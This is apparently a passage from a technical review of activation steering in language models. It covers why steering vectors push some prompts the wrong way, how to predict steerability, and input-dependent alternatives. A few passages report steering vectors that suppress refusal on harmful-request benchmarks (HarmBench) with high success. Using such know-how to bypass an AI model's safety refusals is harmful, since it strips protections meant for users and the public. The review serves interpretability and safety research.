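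For small coefficients, S is the dot product g·v from the earlier theory, where g is the gradient of m. A random vector is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so on average random vectors would lower m on half the prompts. If 50% of a dataset's prompts are anti-steerable, the steering vector gets the sign right no more often than a random vector would on average.

### Forty behaviours in two chat models

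Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions written by a language model to probe other models' opinions, personality and attitudes to risk. A typical question asks whether the model would say a certain sentence, with "Yes" and "No" as the answers. The researchers used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and the other 50% for testing. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

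Slopes varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset had some anti-steerable prompts, meaning prompts with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half. Most prompts clustered around the median slope when it was high, as for willingness to accept a neutral change of goals. When the median was low, as for the preference for immediate rewards, the prompts often fell into two clusters, and one was sometimes below zero.

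The answer labels explain some of this. Vectors usually worked better when "Yes" was the answer that showed the behaviour. They also worked better when a particular letter showed it, but which letter depended on the dataset. It was "B" for accepting a neutral change of goals and "A" for a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. A vector that only pushed towards "B" would raise m when B showed the behaviour and lower it when A did. Half of a balanced test set would then be anti-steerable, which would produce two clusters.

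Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and the Yes/No answers in the training pairs, so balancing alone doesn't prevent the problem. Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter doesn't help either, because that preference shifts m equally with and without steering and so leaves the slope unchanged. The labels explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets but little in others, where most of it remains unexplained.

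*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a related result for function vectors, which stand in for worked examples of a task. The experiment kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. Steering evidently pushed the models partly towards a particular label, whether or not it was correct.

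### Different models and altered prompts

Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models. Across datasets, the models' steerability scores had a rank correlation of 0.769. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1.) Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The models were less similar in how much the slopes varied within a dataset, with a correlation of 0.465.

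They then added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For the belief that humans aren't watching, one version read "You believe you are being watched by humans" and another stated the opposite. They computed vectors under the standard system prompt and applied them to questions with such text in the user's message. In a harder test, they computed the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message discouraged it, or the other way round.

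Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer with the altered ones. The rank correlation of steerability between the two settings was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Average steerability was lower with the altered prompts, especially for Qwen, and a few datasets were far from the trend.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already gave similar answers. The relation was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer), but it is inconvenient because people often want a vector to produce behaviour that the model doesn't show by default.

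### Which behaviours have reliable vectors

Braun and colleagues used 36 of these datasets to look for the cause of the unreliability. They computed each vector for Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new prompts with a coefficient of 1. They counted a prompt as anti-steerable if m fell. About a third of all prompts were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

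Even in the six most steerable datasets, Braun reports that 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that CAA shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction. The mean change in m in these datasets was 2.12 to 3.15. In the six least steerable datasets, about half the prompts were anti-steerable, and the average effect was negative for some prompt formats.

Their first predictor of success is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. Agreement also affects the length of the vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the differences have the same length, then

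average cosine with v = (length of v) / (length of one difference)

In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as v, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The formula then gives average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so a fixed direction can work fairly well even when it points well away from most of the individual differences. For comparison, 250 unrelated differences would give an average cosine of about 1/√250, or 0.06.

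The other predictor is d′, which measures how far apart activations with and without the behaviour are along the steering vector. The two groups hardly overlapped for the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily for the least steerable ones. An experimenter can compute both predictors before steering.

Braun also fitted discriminant analysis and logistic regression to the activations, and these separated the two groups almost completely, even in the least steerable datasets. Showing that those behaviours are linearly separable but still hard to steer would require held-out activations, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random.

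### Similar averages from different vectors

Low agreement doesn't seem to come from badly worded training prompts. Braun and colleagues found similar average effects for all seven prompt formats described earlier, although the vectors often pointed in very different directions. The share of anti-steerable prompts was between 29% and 43% in every format.

The same behaviours also tended to be easy to steer across formats, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. But in Braun's comparison, effects on individual prompts were only loosely related across formats, and the effects of vectors from the format with five worked examples were negatively correlated with those of vectors from several others. Whether a prompt is anti-steerable therefore depends partly on the vector, and if the troublesome prompts for one vector are removed, the next vector may fail on different ones.

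*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason why such different vectors can perform alike. To first order, 86–94% of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the output. For example, if the output depends only on the first two entries of a three-entry activation, then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.24. But vectors that differ only in directions that don't affect the output should have the same effect on every prompt. The vectors from different formats did not, so such directions can explain at most part of the difference between them.

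The comparison of formats also exposes a limit of directional agreement. Adding an instruction to the training prompts raised agreement so much that, in two of the formats, ten pairs were enough for a nearly stable vector. Steering didn't improve. A likely reason is that the same instruction appears in every pair and adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component affects the answer. Agreement scores are therefore useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but a higher score doesn't show that one format is better than another. (The test questions always used the format with filled-in answers, minus the answer, which may have favoured vectors from that format.)

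Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Better training prompts wouldn't fix this, and they suggest more flexible edits for such behaviours. They note that their evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one kind of question. As the earlier example with three pairs of activations showed, the differences between paired activations can also disagree in entries that have no effect on the output.

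### Can agreement predict the result on one prompt?

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption that concepts are directions but allow these directions to overlap. For each prompt, they draw an axis from the current activation to one that would express the concept fluently. A steering vector has one part along this axis and another at right angles to it. They argue that the part at right angles may strengthen either the concept or its competitors, and that one can't tell which from the difference between the two activations.

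For example, suppose the difference is (2, 0) for each of two prompts. For the first prompt, it is the sum of the wanted concept, (1, 1), and a competing concept, (1, −1). For the second, the wanted concept is (1, −1) and the competing concept is (1, 1). A steering vector of (2, 0.5) has the same cosine similarity to both differences, but its second entry steers toward the wanted concept on the first prompt and toward the competing concept on the second.

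On this view, the general trend for a concept can be measured, but the outcome for a given prompt can't be predicted from its difference vector. The experiments are consistent with this. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that in the test by Gao and colleagues, the similarity of difference vectors correlated at only −0.034 with the result of steering on individual samples, and at 0.019 in a repeat on Qwen2.5-14B. Agreement can still predict which behaviours are steerable, because averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the variation between them, but a user can't tell from a high agreement score which prompts are safe.

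### Is the direction missing or just hard to find?

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for poor results with rank-1 steering, which uses a single vector. They argue that a useful direction often exists but that finding the right settings takes many trials. Most comparisons use one or two layers for every concept, but a concept that steers well at layer 40 with a coefficient of 3 may look unsteerable at layer 20 with a coefficient of 1.

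They tested 20 concepts, including maritime language, hedging, humour, sycophancy and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of instructions, one asking for the concept and one against it, and 100 questions. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 500 activation differences per layer (5 instruction pairs × 100 questions). The steering vector is the average difference over the tokens of the answers.

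To choose a layer, they used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. They call the average cosine similarity between all pairs of activation differences at this position the prompt-boundary alignment. Strong steering was more likely at layers with high alignment, and the best layers varied by concept.

A search program then tried 50 combinations of layer and coefficient, using earlier results to choose the next combination. A language model judged the answers to 100 new questions, and the score to maximise was

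U = (concept score + coherence score) / 2

with both scores from 0 to 100. The measure of search cost was the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best U found in that run. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the average from 13.7 trials to 8.2, a saving of 39.8%, and changed the best U by only 0.16 points on average.

The shortcut noticeably reduced the best score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, the best layers were 24 and 25, but alignment at the end of the prompt was highest in earlier layers. Adding the layers with the highest alignment over the answer tokens reduced the number of such failures from eight to four.

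With good settings, the best fixed vector on Gemma 3 27B scored above the average of the five instructions for 10 of the 20 concepts, and above the best instruction for 3, according to the published scores. Results were weaker in the other two models. A perfectly coherent answer that doesn't contain the concept gets 50 points, so the best scores for "evil", 55.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 59.9 on Llama 3.3 70B, are close to no effect. The amount of searching needed to reach 95% of the best score is also hard to interpret in such cases, since 95% of 55.3 is only 52.5.

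### Concept granularity

Some concepts remained difficult even when the search concentrated on promising layers. Robertson and colleagues explain part of the difference by what they call concept granularity:

G = γ / A

Here γ is the average cosine similarity between differences from the same question under different pairs of instructions, and A is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of differences. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, G is 1.2. A high G means that different pairs of instructions give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question. The G reported for a concept is the average over all layers.

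On Gemma 3 27B, G ranged from 0.73 for inventing facts to 1.18 for constant references to books and other media. Values below 1 are possible because differences from separate questions can share the same pair of instructions. Specific concepts, such as adding numbers everywhere, tended to have higher granularity than more general ones, such as a professional tone.

Across the 60 combinations, granularity had a correlation of 0.44 with search cost and −0.46 with the best score. It accounts for about a fifth of the variation in each, so it predicts them poorly for any one concept. The correlation with the best score also holds within each model, so it doesn't just reflect differences between the models. The rank correlations, calculated from the published scores, are −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B.

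A further analysis split the variation in the direction of the differences into three parts. On average, 16% came from the instructions, 42% from the questions and 42% from particular combinations of the two. Robertson and colleagues regard the questions' share as a limit that no single vector can overcome, which seems too strong for two reasons. Random variation alone would attribute about 20% to the questions, because there are a hundred of them. Also, variation in directions that don't affect the later layers wouldn't make a single vector less effective.

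They tried to build better vectors from the same data. Giving less weight to inconsistent instructions changed the average score on eight concepts by 0.1 points. Scaling every difference to length 1 before averaging helped more in some cases. The largest gain was 6.5 points, for the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma 3 27B, where a few very long differences had dominated the average. None of these changes overcame high granularity.

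### What the two sets of experiments can decide

As Robertson and colleagues point out, a failure at one layer doesn't prove that no direction exists. But a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failures in the multiple-choice tests. Tan and colleagues repeated their search over all layers for the datasets with the worst results, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. A larger coefficient won't correct a negative slope either, unless the curve turns upward.

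Those tests can't show that a behaviour has no usable direction, because they included only difference-in-means vectors. A vector trained on the model's output might work where the difference in means fails, as it often did on AxBench. Low directional agreement is therefore evidence against the difference-in-means method, but only indirect evidence against fixed directions in general.

The search experiments can't show that a good vector works on every input, because U is an average over 100 questions and can be high even if the effect reverses on some of them. As on AxBench, reversals would also be hard to detect for a concept such as maritime language, which ordinary answers seldom contain. The search also selected the best settings using the same questions that produced the final scores, so the best scores are slightly inflated.

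The two lines of work also differ in what they steer (opinions and dispositions versus mostly styles), the outputs they evaluate (single answer letters versus free text), and the source of their vectors (filled-in answers versus whole responses). A direct test would run the search on the 36 multiple-choice datasets, include trained vectors, and count the anti-steerable prompts at the best settings found. If steering still moved a third of prompts in the wrong direction, the amount of searching required would not be the main problem.

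Their conclusions are closer than they appear. Granularity measures disagreement between directions, and Robertson and colleagues accept that concepts with high granularity have lower best scores. The dispute is over how many concepts have high granularity, which can't be determined from 20 hand-picked concepts.

### Writing styles in new tasks

Even settings chosen well for one task may not suit another. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They computed the vectors from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" They then chose the layer and coefficient by searching on questions of the same kind, requiring a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100.

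On these short questions, step-by-step structure, bullet points, rhetorical questions, and both formal and informal tone were among the easiest styles to steer in both models. Rhymes, screenplays and conditional sentences were among the hardest. Steering towards emojis worked well in Qwen but not in Llama, while steering towards words that imitate sounds worked well in Llama but not in Qwen. These differences are a partial exception to the idea that steerability depends on the dataset rather than the model.

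Subbiah and colleagues then used the same vectors to write summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, more of them in summaries than in emails. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, which had been among the worst on short questions, became stronger. The drop may be larger than in the tests with altered prompts because the whole task changed, while those tests changed only an instruction placed before the same question.

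The size of the drop is uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so some of the drop may come from the different judges and scales. The search also tested each setting on only five questions, which favours settings that happened to do well on those five. Both problems could make transfer look worse than it is, but they don't easily explain why some styles kept their strength while others lost most of it.

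Adding two style vectors at once also weakened their effects. Even on the original short questions, the average style score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors. Testing a vector for formal tone and a vector for short sentences separately therefore doesn't show how well they will work together.

### Checking a vector before relying on it

These results suggest a test that needs only a few hundred prompts and access to the model's activations:

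1. Collect about 250 contrast pairs, with each answer label showing the behaviour equally often. Set aside two further groups of prompts from the intended use, one for tuning and one for the final test. If the vector is for emails, these should be requests for emails.
2. Compute the pair differences at every layer and their average cosine similarity with the steering vector. A value near 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, means that the differences have almost nothing in common. Use the scores to choose about 15 layers to search, and not to decide between prompt formats.
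3. Search those layers and a range of coefficients on the tuning prompts. If nothing works, try the remaining layers and a trained vector before concluding that the behaviour has no usable direction.
4. On the final test prompts, measure the change in m one prompt at a time and report the share that fell along with the average. For free text, compare the probabilities of two prewritten answers, or use a judge whose scale leaves room on both sides of the unsteered answer. If none of n prompts moves the wrong way, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% for 300 prompts, at 95% confidence.
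5. Sort the reversals by answer label, topic, length and system prompt, then swap the labels on the same questions. If the effect follows the label, the vector is steering the label. If the reversals belong to one recognisable kind of prompt, a separate vector for that kind may help.
6. Compare the share of reversals with the average for random vectors of the same length, and with what a reversal would cost. A vector that makes nine emails in ten warmer and the tenth slightly colder may be good enough. The same rate would be unacceptable for a vector meant to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions.

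## Fixed directions tested against input-dependent ones

If a stored vector pushes some prompts the wrong way, one remedy is to compute or choose a direction for each input. Image-editing researchers compared the two approaches in 2021, and their results are a useful guide to later work on language models.

### Three ways to edit a portrait

StyleGAN, an image generator, turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. Changing the code changes the picture, much as changing a language model's activations changes its text. In *StyleCLIP* (2021), Patashnik, Wu and colleagues edited these codes until the picture matched a written description, such as "purple hair". They measured the match with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. The times below are for one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card.

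| Method | Preparation | Time per image | Does the change depend on the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise the code for each image | None | 98 seconds | Yes |
| Train a mapper network | 10–12 hours for each description | 0.075 seconds | Yes |
| Use one global direction | 4 hours, once for all descriptions | 0.072 seconds | No |

The mapper did best on a complicated edit, turning a face into Donald Trump's. The global direction produced blond hair and squinting eyes but missed the likeness. Both methods could add a mohawk. The global direction also removed wrinkles, which the mapper failed to do. Patashnik and colleagues attribute the mapper's failure to its version of the latent code, which separates attributes less cleanly. Because the two methods use different versions of the latent code, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the direction to each input.

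They also compared the mapper's changes across faces. The mapper could compute a different direction for each face, but for a given description the directions were mostly similar, with average cosine similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. If many vectors have a similarity of 0.8 with one another, each has a similarity of √0.8, or about 0.9, with their average.

### Straight and curved paths

Image researchers also asked whether an edit should follow a straight line at all. A general way to write an edit is as a series of small steps, each depending on where the last one ended:

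hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + ε f(hₙ)

Here ε is the step size and f gives the direction at each point. If f always returns the same vector v, then after N steps

h_N = h₀ + Nεv

which is steering with a fixed direction and a coefficient of α = Nε. A fixed vector is thus the special case in which every path is straight and all the paths are parallel. If f(h) = (−h₂, h₁) instead, the path curves round a circle, as a shift from one weekday to the next would have to.

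Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained both straight and curved paths to zoom, shift, rotate or brighten generated images, and the straight paths worked about as well as the curved ones. The generators had apparently learned to make these edits roughly linear without being trained to.

### Directions found on one prompt and reused

In language models, the method closest to averaging over many examples is to compute a direction from one input and reuse it on others. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, used gradient descent to optimise a vector on a single example. A vector optimised this way to suppress refusal also worked on other prompts, with a success rate of 96.9% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. So a direction found using gradients from one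 input can work well on many others, though refusal is an easy case because many different directions control it.

Another local method uses the Jacobian, the matrix J of rates at which a later layer's activations change with an earlier layer's. A small change v at the earlier layer changes the later one by about Jv. The unit vector with the largest effect is J's leading singular vector, and computing it requires no labels. Mack and Turner's deep causal transcoding (2024) extends this to larger changes by fitting a small network to the response.

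Oozeer and colleagues used this method as a baseline. They learned 256 vectors without labels, tried every vector on 100 samples, and matched each writing style to the vector that most raised a classifier's score for it. The matching therefore still relied on labels indirectly, through the classifier. On single styles, the matched vectors did at least as well as the difference in means in four of five tests.

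### Choosing among several directions

A program can also store a few directions and pick one for each input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, built such a method on Inference-Time Intervention, which steers selected attention heads towards truthful answers. For each head, IDEEA sorts the activations from true answers into two to six clusters, does the same for false answers, and pairs each false cluster with a true one. Each pair gives a direction. Six clusters allow 720 pairings, and IDEEA keeps the one whose directions are most similar to each other on average.

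As the model generates text, the program picks a direction for each token by one of two rules. The first takes the nearest cluster's direction. The second takes the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, to change the activation's direction as little as possible. Either rule requires only a few comparisons per head.

The table gives the combined truth and information score on TruthfulQA, in percent. The IDEEA column shows results for the right-angle rule. Spectral editing, the strongest baseline on average, applies the same projections to every input.

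| Model | Unsteered | Fixed direction | Spectral editing | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 27.1 | 57.2 |

The nearest-cluster rule came first on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, so one of the two versions of IDEEA won on four of the six models. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.9% over the best input-independent baseline, with the largest gain, 23.5%, on Gemma 2 2B. The average seems to cover only the four models where IDEEA won, since IDEEA was 10% behind spectral editing on Llama 2 7B.

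The closest comparison is with the fixed direction, which acts on attention heads chosen in the same way and at the same range of strengths. The right-angle rule beat it on four models and lost on two. Because the strengths match, direction probably accounts for most of the difference. Wang and colleagues tuned the methods less equally, trying 9 combinations of settings for the fixed direction and 45 for IDEEA, which also requires choosing the number of clusters. They scored every method on questions held out from this search, which reduces the advantage of the larger search but doesn't remove it.

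On Llama 2 7B, IDEEA raised the score by making more answers informative. Their share rose from 63.0% to 84.8%, as refusals such as "I have no comment" fell from 36.5% to 8.1%. With the fixed direction, 30.6% of answers were still refusals. IDEEA didn't make the answers more truthful, as 93.7% were true without steering and 92.9% with the right-angle rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful activations form several groups, including one of refusals, and that a single direction easily leads to that group.

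IDEEA also did better than the fixed direction when steering Llama 3 8B from left-leaning to right-leaning opinions (50.6% against 36.6%) and away from toxic replies (84.7% against 79.1%). The IDEEA figures are for the better of its two rules on each task. A sparse autoencoder method did better than both on toxicity, with 91.7%.

### Shifts that follow the data

A method can also let the direction vary continuously instead of choosing it from a list. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with kernel PCA. The method computes curved coordinates, based on squares or cubes of the activation's entries, that capture most of the variation in the training activations. It adds the difference between the class averages in these coordinates, converts the result back into an activation, and then restores the part of the original activation that the coordinates left out. The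 same step in curved coordinates changes each activation in a different direction and by a different amount.

The results varied by model and concept. The table shows the change from the unsteered model, in percentage points for the multiple-choice behaviours and, for the traits, in points out of 100 as scored by a language-model judge.

| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Llama 3.2 1B: curved | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved |
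|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

The straight vector barely moved any of the multiple-choice behaviours on Phi-3.5-mini, yet it worked well on the written traits in the same model. A poor choice of layer or strength for the multiple-choice tests could plausibly explain part of the gap. The curved steps also varied in length, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a better direction from that of a better strength. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that the method may add computation for each token and needs a large, varied set of activations to fit the curved coordinates.

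Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, use a kernel in a different way. A kernel k(h, y) measures how similar two activations are. Their score for an activation h is its average similarity to stored examples with the concept, y⁺, minus its average similarity to stored examples without it, y⁻:

s(h) = mean k(h, y⁺) − mean k(h, y⁻)

The program moves h along the gradient of this score. With the linear kernel, k(h, y) = h·y, the gradient is the average of the y⁺ minus the average of the y⁻. This is the difference in means, and it is the same for every h. With a Gaussian kernel, k(h, y) = exp(−‖h − y‖²/2σ²), each example contributes

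(1/σ²) k(h, y)(y − h)

to the gradient of k, so nearby examples count most. The activation moves towards nearby examples with the concept and away from nearby examples without it.

Suppose each activation is a single number, the examples with the concept are split evenly between −2 and 2, and those without it are at 0. The difference in means is zero, so it gives no direction. With σ = 1, the Gaussian gradient is 0.63 at h = 0.5 and −0.63 at h = −0.5, so each activation moves towards the nearer group of examples with the concept.

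Abdullaev and colleagues compared fixed directions with a kernel method that computes a direction for each input. They tested six behaviours with multiple-choice questions, under a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour. For both methods, they searched every layer and a range of strengths, using 50 validation questions per behaviour and another 50 for the test. This is one of the fairer comparisons of its kind, although they also tuned the kernel method over five kernels and their settings. For a given setting, the code gives every steering step the same length, so the steps differ between inputs only in direction.

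On Gemma 2 9B, the average probability of the intended answer was 80.5% with the difference in means and 83.9% with the selected kernels. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 66.3% and 81.3%. Nearly half of the Mistral gain came from one behaviour, the preference for immediate rewards, where the score rose from 43.8% to 83.9%. Sycophancy scores hardly differed between the methods on either model. The kernels preserved more of the model's general ability than the difference in means did on Mistral (62.3 against 58.8 on a set of short benchmarks) but less on Gemma (56.5 against 59.0).

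In a second experiment, on suppressing refusal, the Gaussian kernel raised the success rate from 91% to 96% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 76% to 86% on Gemma 2 9B, and left it at 94% on Llama 3.1 8B. Each step required computing the distances to 256 stored activations. Abdullaev and colleagues reduced this computation by approximating the kernel with 64 of them, but success fell to 22%, 55% and 3%, respectively.

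Abdullaev and colleagues also ran Curveball in this experiment, where it reached 2% on Qwen and 0% on the other two models at settings that kept perplexity within 5% of the unsteered value. On Qwen and Gemma, it worked only at strengths that raised perplexity beyond this limit. Abdullaev and colleagues note that they fitted Curveball to 256 activations, while Raval and colleagues had used 1,500 to 2,000.

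### Gradients of a small probe

K-Steering, from Oozeer and colleagues, computes a new gradient for each input, as PPLM does, but backpropagates only through a small classifier attached to the activations being edited.

The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units, each of which sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function), and one output score, or logit, per style. Oozeer and colleagues train it on activations at the last token of labelled responses. To steer towards some styles and away from others, the program then does the following:

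1. It runs the classifier on the current activations at every token position.
2. It computes a loss, L = (average logit of the styles to avoid) − (average logit of the target styles).
3. It moves the activations against the gradient, h ← h − αₖ∇L, with step size αₖ = αγᵏ, where k counts the steps from zero and γ sets how quickly they shrink.
4. It repeats this for the chosen number of steps and passes the result to the next layer.

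The hidden layers are what allow the direction to vary. With W₁ and W₂ for the weights of the hidden layers and w for those of one output, the gradient of that output's logit is

W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record which hidden units are active. Only these matrices depend on the input. Two activations that switch on the same units therefore get exactly the same direction, so K-Steering in effect chooses from a very large set of fixed directions.

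K-Steering adds little computation. Activations in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 entries, so one forward and one backward pass through the classifier take about 1.7 million multiplications per token, roughly 0.05% of the number needed to run the model itself. But K-Steering's gradient shows only which change would most affect the classifier's score, whereas PPLM's gradient accounts for how the later layers respond to a change.

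Oozeer and colleagues tested three models on two sets of questions written by a language model. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that suit any of six tones, such as expert, casual or cautious. DebateMix has 978 that suit any of ten debating styles, such as appealing to precedent or shifting the burden of proof. The main test used one gradient step at one layer. When steering toward several styles at once, they used the average of the styles' separate difference-in-means vectors as the fixed baseline.

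For each method and combination of styles, the same search procedure found the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent. A second classifier then scored the results using activations from the last layer. The table gives the average increase in the probability this classifier assigned to the target styles for difference in means, deep causal transcoding and K-Steering, in that order.

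| Styles at once | Tones, OLMo 2 7B | Tones, Llama 3.2 3B | Tones, Mistral 7B | Debate, OLMo 2 7B | Debate, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11 / 0.18 / 0.37 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.29 / 0.56 |
| Two | 0.13 / 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.07 / 0.20 / 0.25 |
| Three | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.09 |

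K-Steering beat the difference in means in 14 of 15 cases. The count in the paper's text is 15, but in its table the difference in means did better for pairs of tones on Mistral. The largest gains were for single styles, which is surprising because the method was designed to combine styles.

The scoring method favours K-Steering. The classifier that scores the results has the same architecture and training procedure as the one that supplies the gradients, although it uses activations from a different layer and was trained on separate data. An edit that raises the gradient classifier's score may persist through the residual stream and raise the scoring classifier's score too, even if the text hardly changes.

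Oozeer and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge the text itself. For each of the 15 cases, they took the combination of styles on which the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most. The judge's choice of winner matched the classifier's in 10 cases. Random verdicts would match at least that often about 15% of the time, and three of the ten wins were by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak support, since the difference should have been clearest in these cases.

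Steering at all layers removed K-Steering's advantage. On six randomly chosen pairs, each with one debating style to strengthen and one to avoid, K-Steering did better on two, worse on two and tied on two. Taking up to ten smaller steps gave similar scores to taking one large step. To remove a style, Oozeer and colleagues reversed the part of the activation along the gradient, and compared this with projecting out the difference in means. The gradient method did better on six of the ten debating styles, but projecting out the difference in means did better on five of the six tones and tied on the other.

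K-Steering also seemed to leave general knowledge intact. Its accuracy on academic questions was identical to the unsteered model's (57.3% on Llama), while steering with the difference in means lowered accuracy to between 52.8% and 55.5%. But K-Steering's push may have been too weak to change the answers on these prompts, which included three worked examples. The loss averages over all token positions, so each token in a prompt of n tokens gets only 1/n of the push it would get alone.

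*Steering Vector Fields* (2026) applies the same principle to a single concept, with a learned score whose gradient sets the direction at each activation. *ODESteer* (2026) follows a gradient in many small steps, so it traces a curved path like those in the image models. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio between two densities, p₊(h) for activations with the concept and p₋(h) for those without it. If both groups are Gaussian, with covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋, the gradient is

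Σ₋⁻¹(h − μ⁻) − Σ₊⁻¹(h − μ⁺)

When the two covariances are equal, h cancels and leaves Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), the fixed direction from discriminant analysis. The direction varies with the input only to the extent that the groups differ in more than their averages. In the two-dimensional example, discriminant analysis detected best but shifted poorly. This may help explain why ODESteer did little on SteerScope, although it improved on earlier methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA in its own tests.

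### A network that produces the vector

A trained generator can also learn from how the later layers respond, and it needs backward passes only during training. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to read a description of a concept and output a steering vector. This network starts as a copy of the language model with some of its later layers removed. During training, they add the vector to the original model's activations and adjust the second network to make the example answers more likely.

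The network has three versions, which differ in their inputs. The first takes only the concept's description, so it produces one fixed vector per concept. The second also takes the user's prompt, and the third takes the model's activations on that prompt. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20, on a scale from 0 to 2. All the test prompts were new, and "new concepts" are those absent from training.

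| What the network reads | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-2B, trained concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, trained concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| Description and prompt | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| Description and activations | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |

This comparison is good evidence for adapting to the input, because all three versions share the same data and training objective. However, the third has extra attention components, so capacity may account for some of the gap. Training fixed vectors better also narrows the gap. Fixed vectors trained with RePS scored 0.606 and 0.892 in the same settings, well above the description-only network on the same kind of test. They still scored lower than the full version on concepts it was trained on, but roughly matched it on concepts left out of its training.

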